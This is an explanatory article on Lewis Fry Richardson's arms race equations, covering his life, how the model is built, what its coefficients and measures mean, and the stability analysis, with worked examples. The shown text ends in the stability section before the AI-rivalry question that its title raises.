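# Richardson's arms race equations: how to build them, test their stability and judge what they say about war and AI rivals

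## Richardson's question and the mathematics needed to follow it

Richardson's arms race equations are a pair of differential equations that describe how fast the armaments of two hostile nations change. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, worked out the first version while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, and printed it in 1919. In the model, each side arms faster the more arms its rival holds, and more slowly as the cost of its own arms rises. Each side also has a standing grievance or goodwill that speeds up or slows its arming, whatever the arms levels are. Depending on the sizes of the coefficients, the two sides' arms may settle at steady levels or grow without limit.

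In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) compares the place of Richardson's two equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Interest in the equations revived strongly during the Cold War, when many people expected the East-West arms race to end in nuclear war, according to *Lewis F Richardson*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Mathematicians still work on them, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) studies versions in which each side responds after a delay.

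### A physicist in the ambulance corps

Richardson (1881–1953) grew up in Newcastle upon Tyne, the youngest of seven children in a Quaker family, and studied at Cambridge. In 1906 he went to work for a peat company, which asked him how best to cut drains in a peat moss given the yearly rainfall. The equations for this problem had no exact solution, so he taught himself to solve them approximately, and later realized that the same method could forecast the weather, according to Ashford (2004) in *Richardson, Lewis Fry*. From 1913 he ran an observatory in Scotland for the Meteorological Office, where he could have stayed through the war. He later wrote that since August 1914 he had felt both an intense curiosity to see war and an intense objection to killing people, and in 1916 he resigned to join the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer corps, in France. Between journeys he calculated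 a weather forecast by hand and worked on a paper about the causes of war. According to the magazine Nautilus, a friend in the unit remembered him explaining, "let x be the will to hate".

The paper became *The Mathematical Psychology of War* (1919), a fifty-page booklet. Richardson paid to print only 300 copies and dedicated it to his ambulance section, according to Google Arts & Culture. He sent copies to his former colleagues, but the mathematics perplexed most of them, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, which combines articles by Ashford and by Anatol Rapoport, an early interpreter of Richardson's work on war.

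He then left the subject for fifteen years. When the Air Ministry took over the Meteorological Office in 1920, he resigned again, telling a Norwegian colleague, "I do not like preparations for war", and earned his living as a teacher. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, reports one explanation for the gap, which is that Richardson hoped the war had been too devastating for another to be likely. He returned to the subject because the Geneva disarmament conference failed. He set out his equations in a letter to the journal *Nature* in 1935, and *Time* magazine reported it alongside that week's news that Japan was threatening China and Italy was mobilising against Abyssinia.

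Richardson published a fuller theory in June 1939, three months before the Second World War, in *Generalized Foreign Politics*, a 91-page monograph subtitled "a study in group psychology". He retired the next year to work on the subject full time. By 1945 he had a book of some 500 pages and no publisher, so he divided it in two and issued both halves on microfilm at his own expense. They were printed as books only in 1960, seven years after his death, with a foundation's subsidy that the royalties more than repaid, according to Körner's *Richardson on war* (1996). *Arms and Insecurity* contains the theory of arms races, and *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* contains his data on wars and smaller-scale killings since 1820.

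### What people would do if they did not stop to think

Richardson wanted to know whether war, which most people attributed to statesmen or accident, followed measurable regularities. Lord Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary in 1914, had written after the First World War that great armaments lead inevitably to war, because when one side arms, the other does too. Richardson cited Grey and expressed his idea in equations. Rapoport traces the approach to meteorology, since weather looks like chance to anyone who doesn't know the physics, and Richardson suspected that war was similar. He therefore left out ultimatums, alliances and territorial ambitions, and kept a few broad tendencies of whole populations.

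Richardson writes in *Arms and Insecurity* that the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, quotes more of the passage, in which Richardson says that the process is "not to be thought of as inevitable" and would occur if "instinct and tradition were allowed to act uncontrolled".

That makes the equations a conditional forecast. If both sides keep reacting out of habit, at constant rates, their arms levels will follow the calculated path. A navigator's forecast that a ship on its present course will hit a rock is not refuted if the crew changes course, and Richardson hoped the two sides would likewise change course. But the condition also makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a race ended because somebody stopped to think. A fair test therefore needs separate evidence that the reactions stayed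 constant over the years in question. Even a good fit would not prove that the two sides acted without thinking, because, as Smith points out, the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of the same type in 1975 from the calculated strategies of two sides in a nuclear war.

Richardson wrote a dialogue with an imaginary critic to answer the objection that a leader may plan aggression like a chess player. He conceded that no description of predictable tendencies could include moves in a chess game. He then asked the critic to picture the chessmen tied by springs to heavy weights beyond the board. The leader moves the pieces, but popular feeling and tradition pull on them. Richardson thought this pull was very strong in some periods. The regularity of the spending figures before 1914 suggested to him that foreign politics had then been rather machine-like, somewhere between the predictability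 of the moon and the freedom of "an unmarried young man". Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints this passage.

He did not oversell any of this. In 1919 he had already warned that the definiteness of a mathematical account may be spurious, and that it may owe its brevity to leaving out the more important things. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, repeats that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, so that one may usefully treat them as deterministic, provided one remembers that the treatment is "a caricature". He also explains there why he reasoned from motives at all. History had supplied only three great arms races, two of which had ended in war while the third was still going on, and nobody can draw reliable statistics from three cases. (The third, between the American and Soviet blocs, ended some forty years later without a war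 between them.)

### Rates of change, equilibrium and growth

One nation on its own is enough to introduce the mathematics. Let x be its arms level, in any convenient unit, and let x′ be the rate of change of x: the number of units per year the nation is adding at a given moment, negative if its stock is shrinking. Suppose that

x′ = g − ax, with g = 10 and a = 0.5.

Here g is a constant push of 10 units a year, and a is the drag from the nation's existing arms. Each unit of arms it already has lowers the rate of arming by half a unit a year. At x = 10 the rate is 10 − 5 = 5, so the level rises. At x = 30 it is 10 − 15 = −5, so the level falls. At x = 20 it is 10 − 10 = 0, so the level stays constant. Such a level is called an equilibrium, and in this equation it is always g/a.

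The level's distance from equilibrium is d = x − 20. Substituting x = d + 20 gives d′ = 10 − 0.5(d + 20) = −0.5d, so the distance shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. Only exponentials behave this way, so d equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−0.5t), where t is time in years and e is about 2.718. The distance halves every 0.693/0.5 = 1.39 years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), whatever its starting size. The equilibrium is stable because the level returns towards it after a disturbance.

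If the sign of a is reversed, making it −0.5, the equation becomes x′ = 10 + 0.5x, and each unit already held speeds up further arming. The equilibrium moves to −20, and a nation that starts with any arms keeps moving away from it.

| Years | Start at 10, a = 0.5 | Start at 30, a = 0.5 | Start at 10, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 26.1 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 23.7 | 61.5 |
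| 4 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 201.7 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 582.6 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 4,432.4 |

The last column shows exponential growth. The distance from −20 doubles every 1.39 years, which is called the doubling time. The arms level itself doubles faster at first, going from 10 to 20 in about seven months, but its doubling time approaches 1.39 years as the level grows.

An unstable equilibrium can also lie at a level that a nation could reach. If a stays at −0.5 and g is negative too, at −10, as if goodwill prevailed, then x′ = 0.5x − 10 and the equilibrium is back at 20. A nation at exactly 20 stays there. One that starts at 21 has about 40 units after six years, and one that starts at 19 has disarmed completely in the same time. So knowing where an equilibrium lies is not enough to tell whether a nation will stay near it.

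The constant g affects where the equilibrium lies, but not whether it is stable or how fast the distance from it changes. With a = 0.5, doubling g from 10 to 20 moves the equilibrium from 20 to 40 and leaves the halving time at 1.39 years. An unstable system may still change very slowly, even in a runaway race, where both sides' arms levels grow without limit. A quantity growing at a rate of 0.5 a year doubles in 1.39 years, while one growing at 0.02 a year takes about 35 years to double.

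With two nations there are two distances from equilibrium, and each affects the other, so neither has to shrink or grow as simply as d did. But there are two patterns in which the ratio of the distances stays constant as they change. In one, both nations are above their equilibrium levels; in the other, one is above and its rival is below. Each pattern grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, called a growth rate (or eigenvalue) of the system, and any departure from equilibrium is a mixture of the two patterns.

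The equilibrium is stable only if both growth rates are negative, and a few calm years do not establish that they are. Suppose the lopsided pattern has a rate of −0.6 a year and the shared pattern a rate of +0.1, and a race begins with ten units of the lopsided pattern and one of the shared. After five years, only half a unit of the lopsided pattern remains and the shared one has grown to 1.6, so an observer might well conclude that the race is settling down. After twenty years, the lopsided pattern has almost vanished, but the shared one has reached 7.4 and is still growing.

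### Stable equations, stable crises, stable peace

Stability in this mathematical sense is a property of the equations. It means that arms levels return to where they were after a small disturbance. Writers on war also use the word for two other things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

A crisis is stable if neither side would gain by striking first. This depends on which weapons the two sides hold and how exposed they are, and hardly at all on whether the totals are growing. Two nations might each keep a constant number of missiles in the open, where a surprise attack could destroy them. The equations would then be at a stable equilibrium, yet in a crisis each government would have a reason to fire first. If instead both nations kept adding missiles to submarines that no attacker could find, arms levels would grow without limit, yet neither side would gain by striking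 first. Smith points out that arms race stability is not the same as strategic stability. Richardson connected the two by suggesting that exponential growth could lead to war, but it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead, and his model does not include a decision to use force.

Peace is stable in a third sense if there has been a lasting decline in the likelihood of war. Studying this does not require the arms race equations, and Richardson used different tools for it. He found that wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a regular pattern in which large wars are rarer than small ones. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, stresses that this model is stationary, meaning that the rules that generate new wars do not change over time. Under this model, the relative peace since 1945 could still be luck, and Clauset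 estimates that it would have to last about another century to rule that out. Gleditsch counters with the work of Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, who find stronger evidence of a real change when they measure deaths relative to population, and who reject the no-change hypothesis with confidence when they also count civil wars.

So proving that an arms race is unstable is not enough to predict war. *From the Archive* (2021), an essay in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, goes further and raises the possibility that arms race theory has made so little progress because "arms race" is mainly a metaphor. People who mistook the metaphor for a real system, largely separate from politics, may then have looked for technical solutions to political disputes. This is a reason to check what the variables in any arms race model stand for before studying how they behave.

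When building or judging a Richardson model, it is best to start with what x and y measure, because the coefficients have no meaning until those quantities are defined. The next steps are to find the equilibrium, test its stability, and then fit the equations to real figures, for which Europe between 1909 and 1913 is the classic case. Once the simple version is understood, it can be extended to include more nations and alliances, delays, nonlinear reactions, and reactions derived from what each side wants. All of this is needed before asking how arms levels relate to the outbreak of war, whether the equations apply to states and companies competing in AI, and what evidence could support a claim that such rivals are in a runaway race.

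## Writing down the two equations and choosing what they measure

For two rival sides, Richardson's equations are

x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

where x and y are the sides' arms levels and x′ and y′ their rates of change. For the moment, let both levels stand for yearly military spending in millions of pounds. In the first equation, ky is the response to the rival's budget, −ax is the drag from the side's own, and g is its standing grievance or goodwill. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with coefficients of its own.

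Suppose k = 0.3, a = 0.4 and g = 10 for the first side, and l = 0.2, b = 0.5 and h = 5 for the second. If the first side spends £80 million and the second £100 million, then x′ = 30 − 32 + 10 = 8 and y′ = 16 − 50 + 5 = −29. At that moment the first side's budget is growing at £8 million a year, while the second's is shrinking at £29 million a year.

### Fear, expense and grievance

Rattinger (1975), in *Rüstungsdynamik im internationalen System*, a German study of arms race models, retraces how Richardson built the equations from a classification of motives. He began with fear of the other side's arms. A state can see that its rival is ready to fight but cannot know whether it means to, so it arms in proportion to what it sees. That gives x′ = ky and y′ = lx, where k and l are the defence coefficients. With these terms alone, the only equilibrium is x = y = 0, and if either side acquires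 any arms, both levels start to grow exponentially. Real states are not always in a runaway race, so Richardson added a term that slows each side's arming, −ax for the first and −by for the second. The fatigue coefficients a and b represent mainly the economic burden of the arms a side already has.

The constants g and h cover what remains, such as old enmities, national prejudice and a country's discontent with its place in the world. In 1951 Richardson described them as feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation". These constants can be positive or negative, while the other four coefficients are positive.

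The grievance terms determine whether disarmament can last. If both sides scrapped all their arms, the equations would reduce to x′ = g and y′ = h, and two aggrieved nations would start arming again at once. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's conclusion that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent". One-sided disarmament does not last either, because the rival's remaining arms push the disarmed side to rearm unless there is enough goodwill to offset them. In *Arms Races*, Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008) give Canada and the United States, at peace since 1817, as a pair with presumably no grievance between them. They add that without a grievance term zero arms would be a stable equilibrium and no pair of nations would go to war, but this is true only if the reactions are weak. If the reactions are strong, a race needs grievance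 to start from zero arms but can continue without it.

It is hard to tell a large g from a large k, since an aggressive state and a frightened one both buy arms. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Rattinger doubts that the two should be separate and suggests moving the motives behind g into k, so that a hostile state reacts more strongly to the same enemy arms. This would change the model's behaviour, because k, unlike a constant g, affects whether the equilibrium is stable.

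Varma's *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race* treats grievance as a fading memory of the rival's past arms. If the rival's arms level stays the same for long enough, the remembered level comes to match it, and the grievance coefficient adds to the defence coefficient. In this model, a strong enough grievance can turn a stable system into a runaway one.

### Units and sizes

The units follow from what x and y measure. Both sides of each equation must have the same unit, which gives these results for yearly spending and for a stock of warheads:

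| Quantity | If x and y are spending | If x and y are stocks | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | £ million per year | warheads | normally positive |
| x′, y′ | £ million per year, per year | warheads per year | either |
| k, l | per year | per year | positive |
| a, b | per year | per year | positive |
| g, h | £ million per year, per year | warheads per year | either |

The defence coefficients have the unit "per year" only if x and y measure the same kind of thing. Smith mentions the historical race between castle builders and makers of siege guns. In that race, k would be in castles per gun per year, so comparing it with l would be meaningless.

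Richardson assumed that a state's defence coefficient, k, is proportional to its size. This is plausible if k reflects a state's ability to respond as well as its desire to, since Luxembourg could be terrified of Germany and still add very few guns a year.

Richardson estimated a typical k from the time a nation needs to catch up with its rival. If the rival's level y stays constant and the first side starts from zero with no fatigue and no grievance, x grows at the constant rate ky and reaches y after 1/k years. He reckoned that Germany, starting in 1933 from a level not far above zero, had caught up with its potential opponents by 1936. This gives 1/k = 3 years, so k is about 0.3 per year.

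Rattinger objects that this calculation ignores fatigue. If a is positive, arming slows as x rises, and x approaches ky/a. It reaches the rival's level only if k is greater than a, and the time needed is then (1/a) ln(k/(k − a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For Germany to catch up in three years with a = 0.4, k would have to be 0.57. With k = 0.3 and a = 0.4, as in the example above, a side without grievances would level off at three quarters of its rival's arms. Ignoring grievance, by contrast, makes the estimate of k too high, because some of Germany's arming after 1933 presumably came from resentment of the Versailles treaty and belongs in g.

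To estimate a, Richardson imagined a nation with no rival and no grievance. Its arms level then follows x′ = −ax and falls to 37% of its starting value in 1/a years, which he called the relaxation time. According to Rattinger, he supposed that this would take about one to three years and put a between 0.1 and 0.9. These figures do not quite agree, since one to three years implies a value between 0.33 and 1, and 0.1 implies ten years. Richardson later used statistics to estimate an average of 1.13. Rattinger distrusts this estimate, partly because some countries had too few figures (Italy had them for only two points in time). Raine and colleagues suggest that the restraint works on the timescale of a parliament's lifetime, which at five years would put a at 0.2.

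So the proposed values of a differ by a factor of more than ten, which is enough to change the model's prediction. An arms race between two similar sides runs away if k is greater than a. With k at 0.3, the race would run away if a is 0.2 and settle down if a is 1.13.

### Spending, stocks or threats

Richardson was inconsistent about what x and y measured. In 1919 the variable was a nation's "warlike activity", as Ashford puts it, and by 1951 it was "war-like preparations". Bellany (1975), in *The Richardson theory of ‘arms races’*, says the first difficulty in studying the theory is deciding what it refers to. He notes that Richardson seems to have first formulated it for stocks of arms. Richardson tested it, however, on military spending.

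Yearly spending and the stock of weapons are easy to confuse. If a navy buys ten identical ships every year at a constant price and retires none, its spending is constant but its fleet keeps growing. So x′ is zero if x is yearly spending, and ten if x is the number of ships. A stock is at rest only when purchases just replace losses, so the same history can look like a race in one version of the model and an equilibrium in the other.

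Spending is a convenient measure because governments publish it every year and it puts soldiers, ships and aircraft into one unit. But Smith points out that it measures a military's inputs rather than its outputs, and that some countries get more capability for their money than others. The results can also depend on the exchange rate used to compare the two budgets. A stock is closer to what a rival fears, and for nuclear warheads a simple count may do. Measuring whole armed forces requires weights for very different weapons, and Rattinger devotes some seventy pages to an index of combat power that would supply them. *A time-integrated Richardson model* (2001) offers a compromise by using scaled defence spending accumulated over time, which is closer to a stock but still based on budget figures.

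Threat is in theory the most natural choice for x and y to measure, since it is what a side reacts to. Richardson held that x and y stood for threat, and that spending was only an imperfect measure of it. But nobody publishes figures for threat, and a modeller who infers it from how strongly the other side reacts has assumed the relationship that the equations are supposed to test.

### Whose arms, and over how long

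The two sides may be states, alliances, individual decision makers or terrorist groups. Richardson preferred to add up the spending of as many allied nations as he reasonably could, because the totals are smoother and depend less on any one government's whims. But an alliance total hides who decided what and treats the allies as a single actor. Greece and Turkey, for example, have long been both allies and rivals, so a combined figure would hide a possible race between them. States are the better choice for explaining why a particular government armed, and alliances are better when their members plan against the same enemy.

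Richardson did not model how any actor reaches decisions. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, calls this a "black-box approach" and contrasts it with later models in which each side follows a deliberate strategy.

The modeller must also choose the period the equations cover. Smith draws on biology, where Richard Dawkins and John Krebs distinguished the race between one fox and one rabbit from the slow evolution of faster foxes and rabbits. Submarines and surface ships likewise compete both in a single pursuit and over decades of design, and the coefficients for one timescale would be useless for the other.

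Most governments set military budgets once a year, so a year is the natural time step. Monthly figures, where they exist, would mostly show the timing of payments. A series covering several decades provides more data, but governments fall and technologies change over that time, so the coefficients are unlikely to stay constant. Richardson's main test covered only seven years, which limits how complicated the model can be. Rattinger points out that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99% of the variation before its fit is statistically significant.

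### Threats minus cooperation

A nation cannot have a negative number of guns, but x can fall below zero in the equations. To give negative values a meaning, Richardson redefined x as threats minus cooperation and measured cooperation by trade. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* writes this as x = U − U₀, where U is a side's defence budget and U₀ is its exports to the other side. A country that spends £60 million on defence and sells its rival goods worth £80 million has x = −£20 million.

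When y is negative, ky is negative too, so the rival's friendliness slows the first side's arming. Coefficients that allow a runaway arms race therefore also allow runaway cooperation, in which each side's trade encourages more from the other. When a critic, Professor Piaggio, asked why infinite spending on arms should mean war and not bankruptcy, Richardson used the redefinition to reply that x was not simply spending.

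By the time Rattinger wrote, scholars agreed that subtracting trade did not work. The economist Kenneth Boulding had said so in the foreword to Richardson's book. One difficulty is that, if the system is stable, each extra pound of exports leads to an extra pound of defence spending. Suppose x settles at 50, with exports of 20 and a defence budget of 70. If exports rise to 30 and stay there, x can return to 50 only if the defence budget rises to 80. Extra trade has the effect Richardson hoped for only if the equilibrium is unstable, when it may tip both sides towards cooperation.

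The history is not encouraging either, since trade between the two European blocs was growing before 1914. Richardson calculated that trade would have had to grow two and a half times as fast as it had fallen after 1929 to stop the arms race of the 1930s. If exports are constant, subtracting them changes only the constant terms, g and h, so a modeller can leave trade out and adjust those terms instead.

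### One coefficient with several meanings

Smith points out that the coefficient a has at least three possible meanings. It may be fatigue, as Richardson intended, or the speed at which a side adjusts its arms to a desired level, or a measure of bureaucratic inertia. The equation is identical in each case. To see the second meaning, write it as

x′ = a(T − x), where T = (k/a)y + g/a.

Here T is a target, and a is how fast the side moves toward it. With k = 0.3, a = 0.4 and g = 10, the side wants 25 units plus three quarters of what its rival has. Britain had a target of this kind before the First World War, when its policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

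The effect of a change in a depends on what a measures. Suppose a doubles to 0.8. If a is fatigue, k and g stay the same, and the level where the side would settle falls by half, to 12.5 units plus three eighths of the rival's arms. If a is the speed of adjustment, the target stays the same, so k and g must also double, and the side reaches it in half the time. If a reflects inertia, a higher value might only mean that officials have become less attached to last year's budget. A government cannot tell from a statistical estimate of a which of these has happened.

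This vagueness is one reason the model has been so widely used, since researchers could apply it to almost any hostile pair by changing what x and y stand for. Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms spending with total casualties and concluded that the equations described the escalation of the war. Rattinger attacked this work, asking why casualties were a better measure than troop numbers and complaining that Alcock found an outside event to explain every kink in the curves. He compared this to testing the law of gravity, finding unexplained irregularities, and declaring the test a success because the gravitational constant must have changed several times.

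Smith points out that any test of the equations also tests the chosen measure, period and statistical method, so any of them may cause a failure. A researcher who wants the equations to pass can keep trying combinations until one works. The best protection is to fix the meaning of x, y and a before looking at the figures.

### Reacting to the gap

A side might react less to its rival's arms as such than to the gap between the two levels. Richardson called this rivalry, as opposed to fear, and wrote it as

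x′ = k(y − x) − ax + g

y′ = l(x − y) − by + h.

Multiplying out the first equation gives x′ = ky − (k + a)x + g, which is the original equation with the fatigue coefficient raised by k. The rival's fatigue coefficient likewise rises by l. Reacting to the gap therefore adds a restraint on each side's own arms that is as strong as its reaction to the rival's arms. With any ordinary fatigue as well, the race can never grow without limit, whatever the values of the coefficients.

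Richardson rejected the rivalry version as a full account because "arms races do occur", though he had "no doubt" that rivalry had some effect. A rise in arms doesn't by itself rule that version out, because arms can rise for years on the way to a high but stable equilibrium. Accelerating growth is better evidence against it. If two similar sides react only to the gap between them, any rise in their total spending must slow down from year to year, but in Europe the yearly increase grew each year between 1909 and 1913.

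Rivalry can still produce a runaway race if each side wants to be ahead. Rattinger proposes replacing y − x with y − px, so that a side feels threatened once its rival's arms exceed a fraction p of its own. At p = 1 both sides want parity, and the race always settles. If both sides have k = 0.9 and a = 0.4, the race runs away when p is below about 0.56, meaning each side wants to be more than 1.8 times as strong as the other.

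### Arming from within

All these versions assume that each side's arming depends on the other's. *Arms Races* (1980), a note subtitled "External Security or Domestic Pressure?", identifies this as the assumption that Richardson's model shares with its best-known successors. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas rejected it. Smith quotes his conclusion that research on the histories of weapons systems shows the action-reaction scheme to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas thought the driving force was each country's own armaments policy, which follows its own imperatives.

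Spending figures alone may not show whether two countries are reacting to each other. Two similar sides with k = 0.5 and a = 0.4 that start from the same level both follow x′ = 0.1x + g. Two countries that ignore each other would follow the same equation, with identical spending curves, if each country's arms industry lobbied for new orders in proportion to its size, adding 0.1 units a year for each existing unit. Smith adds that both countries may also be responding to a third.

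Users of the model can reply that the equations already include some internal causes, through the grievance terms or through the coefficient *a* if it measures inertia. Economists tend to treat the equations as an organising principle to which other causes can be added. Varma concedes that arming is "not wholly" a process of action and reaction, but maintains that each side remains sensitive to the other's technological advances. Senghaas's evidence also concerns particular weapons, and a lobby may get a missile built even if fear of the enemy determines the total budget.

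None of this shows that k is greater than zero, as the model requires. A useful test is to look for a change that at first affects only one side, such as a financial crisis that forces it to cut its budget. If k and l are positive, the rival should then arm more slowly than it otherwise would, whereas a rival that arms for domestic reasons should carry on as before. Statistical studies look for the same effect by checking whether one side's arms help to predict the other's, after accounting for the other side's own past spending. According to Smith, most reviews of these studies find only limited evidence of a stable reaction. India and Pakistan showed signs of a stable reaction between 1962 and 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

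## Finding the equilibrium and testing its stability

Suppose that the two sides do react to each other, so that k and l are positive. At an equilibrium neither side is changing its arms level, so both rates of change are zero:

0 = ky − ax + g

0 = lx − by + h

The first equation can be rearranged as x = (k/a)y + g/a. This is the first side's reaction curve, the level at which it would settle if its rival's arms stayed at y. The second side's is y = (l/b)x + h/b. Both are straight lines, and the equilibrium is the point where they cross. Putting the second expression into the first and multiplying by ab gives abx = klx + kh + bg. Solving for x, and then for y, gives

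x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

In the earlier example, k = 0.3, l = 0.2, a = 0.4, b = 0.5, g = 10 and h = 5. Then ab − kl = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, so x₀ = 6.5/0.14 = 46.4 and y₀ = 4/0.14 = 28.6. If neither side reacted to the other, they would settle at g/a = 25 and h/b = 10. Their reactions nearly double the first side's arms and nearly triple the second's.

The amplification works in rounds. If the first side wants one extra unit for its own reasons, its rival wants another 0.4 (l/b) in response, and the first side then wants another 0.3 (k/a = 0.75 times 0.4). The next round adds 0.09, and the first side's total increase approaches 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 units. The rounds shrink only if kl/ab is less than one, so ab must be greater than kl. This stability condition is correct, but the argument assumes that the sides take turns, whereas in the equations they adjust continuously.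 A proper proof uses the growth rates, which also show how fast arms levels change.

### The two growth rates

Let u = x − x₀ and v = y − y₀ be the distances from equilibrium. Substituting them into the original equations gives

u′ = kv − au

v′ = lu − bv.

The grievances have dropped out, so they cannot affect stability. Now take a pattern in which u and v keep the same ratio while both change at the rate λ. Then u′ = λu and v′ = λv, so (λ + a)u = kv and (λ + b)v = lu. Multiplying these two equations together and cancelling uv leaves (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, which is the same as

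λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

The two solutions are

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)].

The two growth rates have sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. As Olinick (2024) points out in *Using An Arms Race Model To Illustrate Key Concepts and Techniques*, at least one rate is negative because the sum is negative. If ab > kl, the product is positive, so the other rate is negative too and the equilibrium is stable. If ab < kl, one rate is positive. Almost any departure from equilibrium then contains some of the growing pattern, which eventually outweighs the shrinking one.

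*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* calls ab > kl the "survival basis", with economic self-restraint on one side of the inequality and mutual fear on the other. Since these are products, a very frightened nation can be in a stable race if its rival is calm enough. (Delays can upset a race that meets this condition.)

In the example, λ² + 0.9λ + 0.14 = 0, so the growth rates are −0.2 and −0.7 per year. For each rate, the ratio v/u is (λ + a)/k. At −0.2 it is 2/3, so both sides are above equilibrium, or both below, in the proportion three to two. This shared pattern halves every 3.5 years. At −0.7 the ratio is −1, so one side is as far above its equilibrium as the other is below, and the imbalance halves in about one year. If both sides start with no arms, the complete solution is

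x = 46.4 − 45.0e^(−0.2t) − 1.4e^(−0.7t)

y = 28.6 − 30.0e^(−0.2t) + 1.4e^(−0.7t).

### Why the two sides never oscillate

A system of this kind oscillates only if its growth rates involve the square root of a negative number. Here the number under the root is (a − b)² + 4kl, which is positive when k and l are positive. Each side's distance from equilibrium is therefore a sum of two ordinary exponentials, which can cross zero at most once and change direction at most once.

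If the two sides start at 80 and 100, as in the earlier calculation, the first side is already far above its equilibrium of 46.4. But it keeps arming for about a year, reaching 83, because its rival has so many arms. It then declines steadily. An observer who saw the rise and fall might expect another rise, but there will not be one unless the coefficients change or an outside shock occurs.

Arms levels can oscillate if k and l have opposite signs, so that one side cuts its arms when the other adds to its own. If l were −0.3 and the other coefficients stayed the same, the number under the root would be negative (0.01 − 0.36), and the two levels would spiral in towards equilibrium.

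### When fatigue changes sign

The condition ab > kl is sufficient only if both fatigue coefficients are positive. The coefficient a would be negative if a side's own arms made it arm faster, as a strong arms lobby might. The general test is that the sum of the growth rates must be negative and their product positive:

a + b > 0 and ab − kl > 0.

In *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, Dresselhaus (2022) states the test using a matrix with −a and k in the first row and l and −b in the second. The sum of the growth rates is the trace of this matrix, and their product is its determinant.

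Suppose k = 0.3 and l = 0.2 as before, but a and b are both −0.5. The growth rates are then 0.74 and 0.26, so both patterns grow and the system is unstable, even though ab = 0.25 is greater than kl = 0.06. Someone who checked only that inequality would wrongly call the system stable. If only one of the fatigue coefficients is negative, ab is negative and the second condition fails. So two nations with positive defence coefficients can have a stable equilibrium only if both feel some fatigue. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) reaches the same result for any number of nations.

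### Why rivalry alone is always stable

In the rivalry version, each side reacts to the gap between the two arms levels, which replaces a with a + k and b with b + l. The stability condition becomes (a + k)(b + l) > kl. Multiplying out and subtracting kl from both sides leaves

ab + al + bk > 0,

which is always true for positive coefficients. The sum of the growth rates is negative as well, so the equilibrium is stable however strongly the sides react. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives this proof. With k = 1.2 and the other coefficients unchanged, two sides that react to the gap settle at about 14.8 and 11.4 units. The same numbers in the original equations produce a runaway race.

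Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, try a different change, making each side react to how fast its rival is arming rather than to how many arms it has. Arms levels do not change at an equilibrium, so these reactions no longer affect where it lies. In the shared example, it would be at 25 and 10, the levels at which each side would settle alone. The equilibrium is stable if each side answers an increase with a smaller one. The algebra cannot show which of these versions applies, because that depends on how governments behave.

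### Four cases

In the original equations, the outcome depends on whether ab is greater than kl and on whether grievance or goodwill prevails. The table shows the example's outcomes for two values of k and for positive and negative g and h.

| | Grievance (g = 10, h = 5) | Goodwill (g = −10, h = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.3, so ab > kl | Balance point (46.4, 28.6); arms settle there | Balance point (−46.4, −28.6); both sides disarm |
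| k = 1.2, so ab < kl | Balance point (−275, −100); runaway race from any start | Balance point (275, 100); disarmament or a runaway race, depending on the start |

When the system is stable and the sides have grievances, they approach the same pair of arms levels wherever they start. Šiljak shows that if no side has goodwill, arms that start at or above zero never become negative. For two sides, this follows because at x = 0 the first equation gives x′ = ky + g, which cannot be negative. If the grievances then turned into goodwill of equal size, the system would still be stable, and both sides would disarm completely in less than four years.

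When k rises from 0.3 to 1.2, ab − kl falls to 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the growth rates become +0.042 and −0.942 per year. With grievances, both sides arm without limit, but slowly, since the growing pattern doubles every 16 years. The equilibrium is now at negative arms levels, so two sides that start with no arms are already above it and move further away.

Goodwill combined with instability is the most interesting case. The balance point is at 275 and 100, levels that real nations could have. If they were exactly there, they would stay, but a small disturbance would normally send them away. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because the system approaches it along one line and leaves it along another. The line of approach consists of the starting points that contain none of the growing pattern. Since v/u = (λ + a)/k, its slope is (−0.942 + 0.4)/1.2 = −0.452, and its equation is

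y = 224.3 − 0.452x.

Two sides that start above this line end up in a runaway race, and two that start below it disarm. If they have equal arms, the line is at about 154 units each. Starting from 100 each, both have disarmed after about 25 years. Starting from 200 each, the first side has 508 units after 25 years and both are arming. This difference is hard to see early on, because in the first two years of both histories the first side adds arms and the second cuts them. They move in opposite directions at first because the lopsided pattern dies away before the shared one has grown much.

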